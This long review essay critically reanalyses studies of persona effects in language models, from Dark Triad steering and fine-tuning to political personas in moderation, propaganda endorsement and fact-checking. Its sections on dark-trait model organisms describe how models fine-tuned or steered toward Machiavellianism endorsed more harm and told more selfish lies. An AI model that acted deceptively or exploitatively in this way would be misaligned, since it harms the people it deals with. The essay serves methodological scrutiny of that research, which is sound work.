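In most psychology experiments, $s$ measures how much people differ from one another, and a $d$ of 0.8 counts as large. Here $s$ measures how much five runs of one model differ on the same 12 questions. The runs were nearly identical, with standard deviations of 0.05 at baseline and 0.09 under steering, so dividing the difference of 0.77 by about 0.07 gives a $d$ above 10. At a temperature of zero the runs might not differ at all, and $d$ would then be infinite without the model being any more exploitative.

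Berg and Lulla describe the fall in empathy scores for recognising emotions as modest, but the same formula also gives it a $d$ of about 10.

The raw rise of 0.77 is more informative. It is about a fifth of the distance from 1 to 5, and four of the 12 situations account for roughly three-quarters of it. Five runs are enough to show that these answers changed reliably, but not how the model would respond to 12 other situations. The researchers also chose the number and strength of the features with a search scored on the same situations and the SD3, which favours large effects on both.

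They report that the three features together had more effect than the sum of their separate effects. Their figures for the everyday situations don't support this. The separate increases were 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32, which add up to 0.85, slightly more than the combined increase of 0.77.

### Training on questionnaire answers

Fine-tuning can give a model dark traits with very little data. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 318 people the SD3 and tests of empathy, risk-taking, moral judgement and deception. They then fine-tuned seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini version of each, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each training example paired a questionnaire statement with "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever scored higher on the trait. There were 36 examples for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and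 64 for psychopathy, but OpenAI's usage rules excluded 20 of the psychopathy examples for its models. A combined "Dark" version used all three sets.

All the dark versions scored higher than the original models on the SD3, which shares no items with the training data. Training on the opposite answers lowered the average SD3 score from 2.73 to 1.89, so the content of the answers mattered.

The training was less successful at producing separate traits. Every dark version scored highest on Machiavellianism, whatever its training set. The models trained on Machiavellianism even scored higher on psychopathy (3.86) than those trained on psychopathy (3.58).

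The researchers also used a system prompt to instruct the model to simulate personality profiles and reflect "specific traits". Their reported results don't separate the effect of this instruction from that of the examples.

The two studies score affective dissonance, which means taking pleasure in other people's suffering, in opposite directions. High scores go to people who enjoy it in Berg and Lulla, and to people who don't in Lulla and colleagues. Steering raised the score from 1.25 to 2.33 and Machiavellian fine-tuning lowered it from 4.64 to 2.39, but both changes are towards the dark end. Subtracting the fine-tuning scores from 6 puts them on the same scale as the others, where they rise from 1.36 to 3.61. That is a larger change than steering produced, but the final score is still below the 4.42 that the persona prompt reached.

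### More harm of both kinds

Lulla and colleagues used the same two kinds of moral dilemma. The psychologists Conway and Gawronski developed this design in 2013 to separate sensitivity to consequences from aversion to causing harm. If $h_0$ is the rate of endorsing unjustified harm and $h_1$ the rate when there is a utilitarian case, the two quantities are

$$U = h_1 - h_0, \qquad D = \frac{1 - h_1}{1 - U}.$$

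$U$ is the sensitivity to consequences. $D$ is the probability of rejecting harm on principle when consequences don't decide the matter. Applying the formulas to the average rates gives approximate values for each version.

| Training | Harm endorsed, no justification | Harm endorsed, utilitarian case | $U$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 49.6% | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Dark (all items) | 44.3% | 71.9% | 0.28 | 0.39 |
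| Narcissism | 40.3% | 67.5% | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Psychopathy | 50.2% | 70.6% | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Machiavellianism | 54.0% | 71.2% | 0.17 | 0.35 |

The Dark models endorsed both kinds of harm about 22 percentage points more often. Their $U$ hardly changed, so they distinguished justified from unjustified harm about as well as before, but their threshold for endorsing harm in general was lower.

Machiavellian and psychopathic training also reduced $U$, which suggests some loss of discrimination. This evidence is weaker because rates of unjustified harm varied widely across models and runs, with standard deviations of about 27 points.

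The Machiavellian models' endorsement of unjustified harm rose by 32 points, and their endorsement of utilitarian harm rose by 22. Lulla and colleagues say that these models mirror the human results, but the pattern is nearly the reverse. In humans, endorsing harm for a utilitarian purpose helped to predict Machiavellianism, while endorsing unjustified harm contributed almost nothing.

The fine-tuning itself may have made the Dark models' answers more extreme. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on either insecure or secure code and had it answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 personas. The share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. A version trained on harmless questionnaire answers would show how much of the change in the Dark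 models comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

### Whether dark traits make a model lie

Both Dark Triad studies used a game in which a sender sees the payoffs of two options and tells a receiver which one is better for the receiver. In three of the six rounds, a lie benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. In the other three, honesty helps the receiver and costs the sender little or nothing.

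| | Berg and Lulla | Lulla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.3 70B | Seven, including Llama 3.3 70B |
| Method | Steering, or a Machiavellian persona prompt | Fine-tuning on 36 to about 140 answers |
| Temperature | 0.5 | 1 |
| Selfish lies | No change under any condition | Rose from 1.03 to 1.44 out of 3 in the Dark models |

Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training has protected against dishonesty more thoroughly than against exploitation. If so, fine-tuning might remove a protection that steering leaves in place. This is possible, but the steering study's game probably couldn't have detected a change in honesty. When the researchers swapped the payoffs of the two options, Llama still recommended Option B. The swap changed whether that recommendation was a lie, so the number of lies depended on how the researchers had arranged the payoffs.

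The persona prompt's results were different in the everyday situations. The 12 answers averaged 4.83 out of 5, or 58 points out of a possible 60, so none can have scored below 3. Two of the situations involve deception: letting a colleague take the blame for something and hiding a defect from a car buyer. Both scored 1 at baseline, so the persona prompt must have raised each score by at least two points.

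Steering with the contrast features left these two situations at 1, but it made the model more willing to let a misunderstanding continue when the model benefited, and to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Berg and Lulla count the first as exploitation and the second as harm, though both involve withholding information from someone. Their results support the conclusion that steering increased some kinds of self-serving concealment and left others unchanged, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

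Lulla and colleagues argue that the increase after fine-tuning shows the models generalised to deception without being trained on it, since the questionnaire items never instruct them to deceive. But several items come close: the Machiavellian models learned to disagree strongly that there is "no excuse for lying to someone else" and that honesty is always the best policy. The narcissism items have much less to do with lying, yet the models trained on them told the most selfish lies (1.62 out of 3), which is better evidence of generalisation.

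The same models also gave fewer honest answers when honesty helped the receiver (60%, down from 80% at baseline), and their selfish lies rose from 34% to 54%. Both rates moved towards 50%, as they would if the models had begun to answer more randomly. The researchers acknowledge that the fine-tuned models had become worse at following instructions. Random answering could account for much of the change in the game, but it can't explain all of the results, because endorsement of utilitarian harm moved away from 50%.

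The comparison with humans is also inconclusive. Lulla and colleagues found that people who told more selfish lies tended to be more narcissistic. But when they tested their regression on participants it hadn't been fitted to, it predicted narcissism slightly less accurately than assigning everyone the average score.

The apparent conflict therefore comes from one test that probably could not detect the effect of payoffs and another that may have measured noise. Researchers could resolve it by applying steering, prompting and fine-tuning to the same model and varying which option is better. They could also add rounds in which lying gains nothing, since a strategic liar would lie mainly when there is something to gain.

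### Dark personas as caricatures

Bargaining games measure selfishness more simply. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) had 17 open models divide €40 with another player, who could accept the offer or leave both with nothing. The model could propose either an equal split or keeping €32 for itself. Its persona prompt described one of five levels of the "dark factor", the selfishness shared by aversive traits. The share of equal splits fell from 91% at the lowest level to 17% at the highest, a decline 34% steeper than among 4,166 people who had played the same game.

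This result is hard to interpret as an effect of personality because the prompts nearly dictate the choice. The prompt for the lowest level tells the model to put fairness above personal gain, and the prompt for the highest tells it to pursue its own interests ruthlessly. The paper also covers players who respond to offers, but it gives contradictory accounts of how people with dark traits behave in that role, so only the results for proposers are usable.

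*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* tests the Big Five traits instead, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agreeableness had the strongest influence on cooperation in every model, but even extreme personality settings did not produce clearly exploitative play. Low agreeableness, which all three dark traits share, was not enough, so prompts may have to describe selfishness explicitly before models exploit a partner.

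A 2026 study by Nuermaimaiti Wubuli's team, summarised in Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, also found exaggeration. The team compared 404 people in China with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek models playing dark or benevolent characters. Dark traits were associated with less sensitivity to moral norms in both people and models, but in the models that sensitivity fell almost to zero. The models also gave practically the same answers as Machiavellian, narcissistic, psychopathic and sadistic characters, even though the prompts explained how the traits differ. Like the fine-tuned models, they seem to produce a generally dark character more easily than one with a particular dark trait.

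### Variation between personas and within one

The variation among ordinary personas is a useful baseline for judging whether a dark persona's effect is large. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 questions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each model played 100 personas from PersonaHub and, as each persona, answered every question ten times on a scale from 0 to 5, at a temperature of 0.1.

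For persona $p$ and question $q$, let $\mu_{pq}$ be the average rating and $\sigma_{pq}$ the standard deviation of the repeated ratings. The researchers define robustness $R$ and susceptibility $S$ as

$$R = \frac{1}{\operatorname{mean}_{p,q}(\sigma_{pq})}, \qquad S = \operatorname{mean}_q\big(\operatorname{sd}_p(\mu_{pq})\big).$$

$S$ is the typical spread between different personas' answers to a question. $1/R$ is the typical spread when one persona answers the same question repeatedly, so it is easier to compare with $S$ than $R$ is.

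| Model | Spread within a persona ($1/R$) | Spread between personas ($S$) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

The spread between personas was similar in all 15 models, from 0.66 to 1.04. Steering shifted answers in the everyday situations by 0.77 on average, which is about as large as the ordinary difference between personas. The comparison is rough because the questions and scales differ, but it gives a better idea of magnitude than a $d$ of 10.62.

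The variation in repeated answers under the same persona differed by a factor of 33 across models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always repeated its answer. DeepSeek V3's repeated answers varied almost half as much as its answers across personas, so a difference between two personas could easily be due to chance if each had answered only once. These figures are for a low temperature. In the OpenAI models, for which Costa and colleagues could calculate the effect of temperature, consistency fell quickly as the temperature rose.

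Personas changed the models' ratings of some values more than others. Without a persona, the average rating was 4.11 for care and 1.95 for purity. One persona raised the purity rating to 4.40 and another lowered it to 1.02, while their care ratings were 4.20 and 2.91, respectively. The study had no human respondents, so it does not show whether the personas answered as the people they represent would.

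A model's developer accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale) but had no clear connection with susceptibility. Costa and colleagues infer that post-training determines how consistent a persona is, and that pre-training determines how far personas differ. The later fine-tuning experiments support the claim about post-training. On average across GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models, fine-tuning on secure code reduced robustness by 60%, and fine-tuning on insecure code reduced it by 75%. But insecure code also raised susceptibility by 70%, so fine-tuning can also change how far personas differ.

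### Blame in everyday conflicts

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge who was at fault in specific conflicts, rather than using questionnaires about general values. They took 131 real conflicts from a Reddit forum, all of which had divided human readers. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B with 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, class, politics and personality. The models rated blame on a scale from 1 (strongly on the person telling the story) to 5 (on the other people involved).

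Politics and personality had the largest effects, and social class had no detectable effect. Authoritarian right-wing personas blamed the narrator most, and libertarian left-wing personas blamed the narrator least. Open and agreeable personas were more lenient than conscientious ones.

Adding a persona had a small average effect, which differed between models. GPT-4o's rating was 2.86 without a persona and averaged 2.72 over a sample of 100 personas. Reversing the order of the two answer options had nearly as large an effect, lowering the average from 2.72 to 2.59. In Llama and Qwen3, personas raised the average rating.

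Telling GPT-4o to imagine being one of the people in the conflict had a much larger effect. Its rating rose to 3.30 when it imagined being the narrator and fell to 1.82 when it imagined being the narrator's opponent, although the facts of the conflict were the same. A persona with a stake in the outcome may therefore change a moral judgement more than one defined only by personality.

Liu and colleagues also paired personas that disagreed and had them debate for up to five rounds. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones, and open and agreeable personas did so more often than their opposites. The models assigned higher probabilities to their ratings by the end of a debate, whether or not they had changed their answers.

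### Self-driving cars and political personas

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used the participants' demographics to compare personas with real people of the same description. The study gave 10,000 such dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, all now old models, under 14 personas in seven opposing pairs.

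For each of nine features, such as being young or having high social status, they estimated how much the feature changed the probability that a character would be spared. Each persona thus had nine numbers between −1 and 1. The distance between two opposing personas is the ordinary geometric distance between their two sets of numbers:

$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9} (a_i - b_i)^2}.$$

Among people, the largest distances were between age groups and between men and women, while conservatives and progressives made similar choices. In GPT-4o, politics had by far the largest effect, with a distance of 0.48. Conservative personas favoured people of high social status, while progressive personas reversed the model's usual preference for high-status people. No human group reversed any of the nine preferences.

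The progressive persona also made GPT-4o a poorer match for the people it was meant to represent. The distance between its choices and those of real progressives was 1.16, compared with 0.85 between the choices of the model without a persona and those of all human participants.

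## Political identity in content moderation and the endorsement of messages

In the Moral Machine experiment, political personas changed GPT-4o's choices more than any other kind of persona, but those choices had no correct answers. Content moderation comes closer to having correct answers, because human annotators have already labelled which posts are hateful. Researchers can therefore test whether a political persona makes a model worse at recognising hate speech or only changes how readily it flags a post. Civelli and colleagues published figures that can help to answer this question, although they didn't analyse them this way.

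### Choosing the extreme personas

The method for placing personas on the political compass comes from *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2024). Civelli and colleagues applied it to all 200,000 PersonaHub descriptions with six open models. Three are text-only (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B), and three also accept images (Idefics3 8B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 32B).

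The researchers then chose 100 personas per model from each quadrant of the compass. They based 60% of each persona's selection score on distance from the centre and 40% on closeness to the quadrant's diagonal. A persona at (8, 2) is almost as far from the centre as one at (6, 6), but it ranks lower because it is extreme on only one axis. For posts about politics, they instead used the 200 personas farthest to the economic left and the 200 farthest to the right.

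Some of the chosen descriptions are plainly political, such as a socialist who argues that free trade perpetuates inequality, but others are not. One of the libertarian-left examples is a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball. Each model also had its own set of extreme personas, so a difference between two models may come partly from the personas.

The moderation prompt instructs the model to reflect the persona's "values, biases, worldview and sensitivity level to hateful content", and to decide whether the persona would consider the text hate speech. Some change in how readily the model flags posts therefore follows from the instructions.

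### Similar accuracy, different errors

The largest test used 10,000 statements, some of them hateful towards groups such as women, Muslims or Black people. Personas hardly changed the average accuracy. Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.808 without a persona and 0.813 across the personas, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.780 without a persona and 0.783 across them.

Recall, the proportion of hateful statements that the model flags, varied much more. In Llama 3.1 70B it ranged from 0.738 for authoritarian-right personas to 0.835 for libertarian-left ones. The published recall, precision and flag rates imply that about 22% of the statements were hateful, which lets us reconstruct the average decisions of both groups of personas.

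| Llama 3.1 70B, 10,000 statements | Authoritarian right | Libertarian left |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful and flagged | 1,610 | 1,820 |
| Hateful but missed | 570 | 360 |
| Not hateful but flagged | 1,540 | 1,850 |
| Not hateful and not flagged | 6,280 | 5,970 |
| Accuracy | 78.9% | 77.9% |

A platform using the libertarian-left personas would miss 210 fewer hateful statements and wrongly flag 310 more harmless ones. Accuracy differs by only one percentage point because these changes nearly cancel out.

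Treating recall as the hit rate also gives approximate signal detection measures. In Llama 3.1 70B, the threshold $c$ falls from 0.11 for the authoritarian-right personas to −0.13 for the libertarian-left ones, while the sensitivity $d'$ rises from 1.49 to 1.69. The libertarian-left personas therefore separate hateful from harmless statements slightly better. Their accuracy is still lower, because harmless statements outnumber hateful ones by almost four to one and accuracy therefore favours personas that flag fewer statements.

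In the other two text models, sensitivity ($d'$) hardly changes, rising by 0.02 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.07 in Qwen2.5 32B, while the criterion $c$ falls by 0.09 and 0.14. Even the larger rise in Llama 3.1 70B may be partly an effect of pooling, because its authoritarian-right personas agreed less with one another and pooling raters with different thresholds lowers $d'$. Overall, the personas mainly changed how readily the models flagged statements.

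Civelli and colleagues' conclusion that left-leaning personas are more likely to call content harmful is too broad. In Qwen2.5 32B, only the libertarian-left personas had clearly higher recall (0.796), and the authoritarian-left personas had the lowest of the four groups (0.727).

Accuracy also wasn't stable in every model. On 458 memes, Qwen2.5-VL 7B's accuracy fell from 0.638 without a persona to 0.573 with one. About 45% of the memes were hateful, so a model that flagged none of them would score about 0.55. With personas, Qwen2.5-VL 7B flagged almost none, only 3 to 6%.

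### Agreement within and between quadrants

Civelli and colleagues also measured how often pairs of personas made the same decision, using Cohen's $\kappa$, which compares two raters and has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. The effect size is Cohen's $d$, based here on the spread among pairs of personas.

| Statements and model | Same political group | Different groups | Effect size $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
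| General hate, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.16 |
| General hate, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.856 | 0.828 | 0.38 |
| General hate, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.63 |
| Political hate, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.654 | 0.562 | 0.56 |
| Political hate, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.639 | 0.517 | 0.86 |
| Political hate, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.583 | 0.414 | 0.90 |

Personas agreed more within their own political group than with other groups, and this gap was larger in the bigger models and for political content. Civelli and colleagues infer that larger models represent ideological groups more distinctly. But only the two Llama models allow a size comparison within one family of text models, and a difference in thresholds could produce much of the pattern.

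In Llama 3.1 70B, authoritarian-right personas flagged 31.5% of the general statements and libertarian-left ones flagged 36.7%. Two personas with those rates must disagree on at least 5.2% of the statements. Their average $\kappa$ of 0.797 corresponds to disagreement on roughly 9%, so the difference in flag rates accounts for more than half of their disagreement. The gap between the highest and lowest flag rates was 2.4 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 4.3 in Qwen2.5 32B and 5.2 in Llama 3.1 70B. The models rank in the same order by effect size.

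The quadrants are also not always coherent groups. In all three text models, authoritarian-left personas agreed slightly more with personas from at least one other quadrant than with one another. In Llama 3.1 70B, $\kappa$ was 0.851 among authoritarian-left personas and 0.862 between them and the libertarian right.

### Hate aimed at the left and at the right

A difference in threshold can't explain all the results for political hate. Civelli and colleagues compared how often far-left and far-right personas flagged 688 Reddit statements that annotators had labelled as hateful towards a political group. They report odds ratios, which divide the left personas' odds of flagging a statement by the right personas' odds. A group that flags a proportion $p$ of the statements has odds of $p/(1-p)$. Ratios above 1 mean that the left personas flagged more.

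| Target of the statement | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2.14 | 1.98 | 2.19 |
| Communists | 2.47 | 1.63 | 1.78 |
| Democrats | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.93 |
| Left-wingers | 2.12 | 1.74 | 2.23 |
| Right-wingers | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Republicans | 1.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Conservatives | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, left personas flagged more hate against every target, which mostly reflects a lower threshold for flagging. In the two larger models, left and right personas each flagged more of the hate against their own side than the opposing personas did. With Llama 3.1 70B, left personas flagged 69.6% of the statements attacking liberals, compared with 51.0% for right personas. For statements attacking right-wingers, left personas flagged 63.1% and right personas 75.9%. If the personas differed only in their overall threshold, the same side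 would flag more in both cases, so they must treat the targets differently.

Every statement in the set is hateful, so the experiment can't measure false alarms or show that either side recognises hate against itself more accurately. A left persona might flag any harsh criticism of liberals, including criticism that no annotator would call hateful. Adding ordinary political criticism of each group would show whether the persona changes sensitivity ($d'$) or only the threshold for flagging statements about that group.

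### Endorsing persuasive messages

*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) examines endorsement rather than moderation. It tests six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Yi-1.5 9B and Aya Expanse 8B. The prompt told each model that it was a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user and asked how likely it was to endorse a text, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely).

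The texts were 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine and 3,532 passages from news articles. Half of each set contained one of four persuasion techniques: slogans, name-calling, emotionally loaded language, or an appeal to fear or prejudice. Antelmi and colleagues analysed the ratings with a linear mixed-effects model:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \gamma_l + \beta_L L + \beta_R R + P\,(\beta_P + \beta_{PL} L + \beta_{PR} R) + \epsilon.$$

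$Y$ is the rating that language model $l$ gives a text. $P$ is 1 if the text contains a technique, $L$ is 1 for the left-leaning user and $R$ is 1 for the right-leaning user. All three are otherwise 0, so the terms in brackets count only when a technique is present. $\gamma_l$ allows each language model to rate everything somewhat higher or lower than the others, and $\epsilon$ is the remaining error. For the tweets, the estimates are:

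- $\beta_0 = 2.916$, the typical user's rating of tweets without a technique;
- $\beta_P = -0.813$, the change for that user when a technique is present;
- $\beta_L = 0.439$ and $\beta_R = 0.518$, the changes for left and right users when no technique is present;
- $\beta_{PL} = -0.130$ and $\beta_{PR} = 0.810$, the interactions.

An interaction term is the difference in a technique's effect between a partisan user and the typical user. For the left-leaning user, the effect is −0.813 − 0.130, or −0.943, slightly stronger than for the typical user. For the right-leaning user, it is −0.813 + 0.810, or practically zero. Adding up the terms gives the average rating in each condition.

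| User | Tweets, no technique | Tweets, technique | News, no technique | News, technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 2.92 | 2.10 | 3.18 | 3.05 |
| Left-leaning | 3.36 | 2.41 | 3.15 | 3.04 |
| Right-leaning | 3.43 | 3.43 | 3.39 | 3.55 |

The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning users is 0.08 for tweets without a technique and 1.02 for tweets with one. In the news passages, it grows from 0.24 to 0.51. The interaction in those passages is 0.288 for the right-leaning user and indistinguishable from zero for the left-leaning one. Antelmi and colleagues describe the pattern as polarisation, but the left-leaning user rates tweets with a technique lower much as the typical user does, and the right-leaning user is the exception.

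These estimates are less certain than their small standard errors make them look. The equation lets the average rating vary between language models but assumes that every model responds equally strongly to a persona, although the split was clearest in Llama, Qwen and Aya. The standard errors therefore give little information about how a model outside the six tested would behave.

Replacing "endorse" with "support" and reversing the scale also changed individual tweet ratings by an average of 1.05 points, about as much as the largest gap between left and right. Many of those changes may cancel out when the ratings are averaged, and Antelmi and colleagues report that the main patterns remained broadly the same.

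### Technique or political side

The right-leaning user may be indifferent to persuasion techniques or agree with the tweets that contain them. The tweets come from a dataset for detecting Russian propaganda, which Maarouf, Bär and colleagues (2023) describe in *HQP*. Annotators were instructed to count misinformation and slogans that favoured the Russian government, but not propaganda for anyone else.

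One example is a tweet that begins "STOP RUSSIAN AGGRESSION", demands that Russia lose its seat on the Security Council and ends with the hashtags #StopPutin and #StopRussia. The dataset labels it as not propaganda, although it consists almost entirely of slogans. The dataset does label as propaganda a tweet about "Ukraine nazis" shelling a district of Donetsk.

Human annotators labelled propaganda and its stance, but Maarouf and colleagues assigned techniques automatically, by matching phrases in each tweet to a list. In the version that Antelmi and colleagues used, it seems that only propaganda tweets received a technique label, since 4,037 of their tweets have one and the original dataset contains 4,610 propaganda tweets, but this isn't certain. If so, the tweets labelled as containing a persuasion technique are largely those that favour Russia, and the anti-Russian slogans are in the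 comparison group.

The explanation would then be that the typical and left-leaning users dislike pro-Russian tweets, while the models associate a right-leaning user with more sympathy for Russia or more hostility to Ukraine's Western supporters. The much smaller interaction in the news passages fits this explanation, because those passages cover many subjects and human annotators labelled their techniques.

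The news passages may have a milder version of the same problem. The right-leaning user's endorsement rose most on subjects such as border security, immigration arrests and Facebook censorship, where a passage with loaded language may also favour the right. Antelmi and colleagues analysed each topic separately and found a fairly consistent pattern across the tweets, but this doesn't remove the confound, because the labels may favour the same side within every topic.

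Some of the propaganda doesn't obviously appeal to the right. One tweet calls NATO "an instrument of white power" and urges readers to join protests, which sounds closer to the far left. Researchers could label every tweet by the side it favours and repeat the analysis for each side. A better test would be to write four versions of each message, pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian, each in plain and in loaded language. If the right-leaning user didn't mark down loaded language on either side, technique would be the right explanation.

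### Partisan groups and an instruction to be accurate

Neither experiment has a correct answer independent of what people find hateful or agreeable. By contrast, Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025), in *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, asked partisan agents to judge whether claims were true. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B on 5,000 short political claims and 5,000 longer election news items, each set half true and half false. The short claims came equally from Democrats and Republicans.

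Four agents discussed each item. Each agent gave a verdict, tried to convince the others, considered their views, and then gave a revised verdict. When all four were assigned the same party, accuracy fell after the discussion in every model.

The researchers tried several remedies. In one, they added a step after the first verdict, telling the agents to determine accurately whether the item was true and not to let their political affiliation influence them. Another was a profile of a "global political citizen", who empathises with people of other parties. They also tried groups with two agents from each party.

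| Proportion correct after discussion | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.598 | 0.444 | 0.400 |
| Republicans | 0.601 | 0.377 | 0.390 |
| Democrats, accuracy instruction | 0.664 | 0.501 | 0.520 |
| Republicans, accuracy instruction | 0.632 | 0.450 | 0.460 |
| Democrats, citizen profile | 0.678 | 0.581 | 0.525 |
| Republicans, citizen profile | 0.661 | 0.550 | 0.516 |
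| Mixed group | 0.674 | 0.544 | 0.493 |

The accuracy instruction improved every group by 3 to 12 percentage points. If partisan loyalty had made Republican agents less accurate, the instruction should have helped them more than it helped Democratic agents. This happened only in Llama. In Qwen, the gap between the parties grew from 1 point to 6. In GPT-3.5, the Republican groups were slightly more accurate than the Democratic groups on both datasets without the instruction, so they had no deficit to remove.

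It is also unclear which part of the instruction helped. The extra step gave the agents another chance to think, asked for accuracy, told them to set politics aside and left their party out of the prompt. The citizen profile worked at least as well in every group, although its aim was political tolerance, so weakening the partisan identity may have mattered more than asking for accuracy. An experiment could separate these effects by giving one group only the request for accuracy, a second only the request to ignore politics, and a third an extra turn with neither request.

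The low scores are a more serious problem. When half the items are true, the proportion correct equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(H - F),$$

where $H$ and $F$ are the hit and false-alarm rates. Calling everything true, or everything false, gives 0.5. A changed threshold therefore can't push a judge with any real sensitivity below that. Llama's Republican score of 0.377 would mean that it called false items true about 25 percentage points more often than true items. Systematic errors of that size are possible, but missing or badly formatted answers counted as wrong would also lower the score. In that case, part of the improvement could come from agents giving more usable answers. Borah and colleagues also report no group without a party, so their results can't show whether a partisan persona reduces accuracy in the first place.

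In a second experiment, agents learned how well other agents identified a meaningless pattern in sentences and what those agents thought about politics, then chose whose answer to consult. When offered a like-minded source that was right half the time and a political opponent that was right 80% of the time, they chose the like-minded source in 72% of cases with GPT-3.5, 89% with Llama and 83% with Qwen. A reminder to pick the source more likely to be correct, which didn't mention politics, reduced the figure considerably for Qwen, to 65%, but only to 67% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for Llama.

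The improvements do not necessarily show that the agents had been reasoning like people who want their own side to be right. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political opinion with ten models that had no personas. In the original studies, researchers had encouraged people either to be accurate or to side with their party. No model's changes in opinion across these conditions closely matched people's, and the highest correlation in any one study was 0.53. An instruction to be accurate can therefore change a model's answers without working as it does in people.

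### Stereotype, portrayal or choice of items

A difference between left and right personas can arise in at least three ways. The model may have learned a stereotype of partisans that exaggerates their differences. It may portray real differences accurately. Or the items may favour one side, so that a persona looks less discerning or more gullible only because it prefers its own side.

The choice of items may well explain the results of the tweet experiment and the finding that Republican profiles shared true and false news at similar rates. It can't easily explain the larger models' results for political hate, because left and right personas judged the same statements and each side flagged more of the hate against its own side. If the attacks on liberals were simply more severe than those on conservatives, both groups should have flagged more of them.

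The two remaining explanations, stereotype and portrayal, predict effects in the same direction but of different sizes, so separating them requires answers from real people. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared real Americans' survey answers with answers simulated by Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They calculated how much of the variation in each set of answers was explained by political views. For confidence in banks, the share was about 1.5% among real people and up to 67% in the models.

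*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) similarly concludes that models place the two American parties on political issues with some accuracy, but tend to put them further apart than human respondents do.

These findings make exaggeration likely in moderation too, but they don't establish it, because giving survey opinions and judging hate speech are different tasks. The growth of partisan differences with model size doesn't establish it either. Civelli and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at adopting personas, but in the survey comparison the larger models' portrayals were no more accurate. They exaggerated the influence of politics at least as much as the 8B model's did.

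A direct test of whether models caricature partisans would ask committed left-wing and right-wing people to label the same Reddit statements, along with ordinary criticism of each side. The models would then label them with personas based on those people's own descriptions. If 60% of the left-wing participants and 52% of the right-wing participants flagged an attack on liberals, the odds ratio would be about 1.4, and a model's ratio of 2.2 would exaggerate the difference between the groups. If the participants' ratio were also close to 2.2, the model would be portraying them accurately.

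## Whether personas judge news as people with those traits do

Psychologists have asked thousands of Americans to judge headlines, so researchers can compare a persona's judgements of news with real people's. The human evidence is much stronger for political party than for the Dark Triad, and most of it is about which news people believe rather than which news they share.

### Party and discernment in people

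Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled the raw answers from 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about whether headlines were true. They used signal detection theory to separate sensitivity (how well people told true headlines from false ones) from threshold (how readily they answered "true"). The average sensitivity ($d'$) was 1.19, and people had no overall tendency to favour either answer.

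| Characteristic | Change in sensitivity | Change in readiness to answer "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Republican, compared with Democrat | −0.42 | 0.12 |
| Older | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| Female, compared with male | 0.01 (not reliable) | −0.07 |
| Better at analytical thinking | 0.66 | −0.19 |
| Headline favours own party | 0.10 (not reliable) | 0.29 |
| Headline seems familiar | 0.16 (not reliable) | 1.03 |

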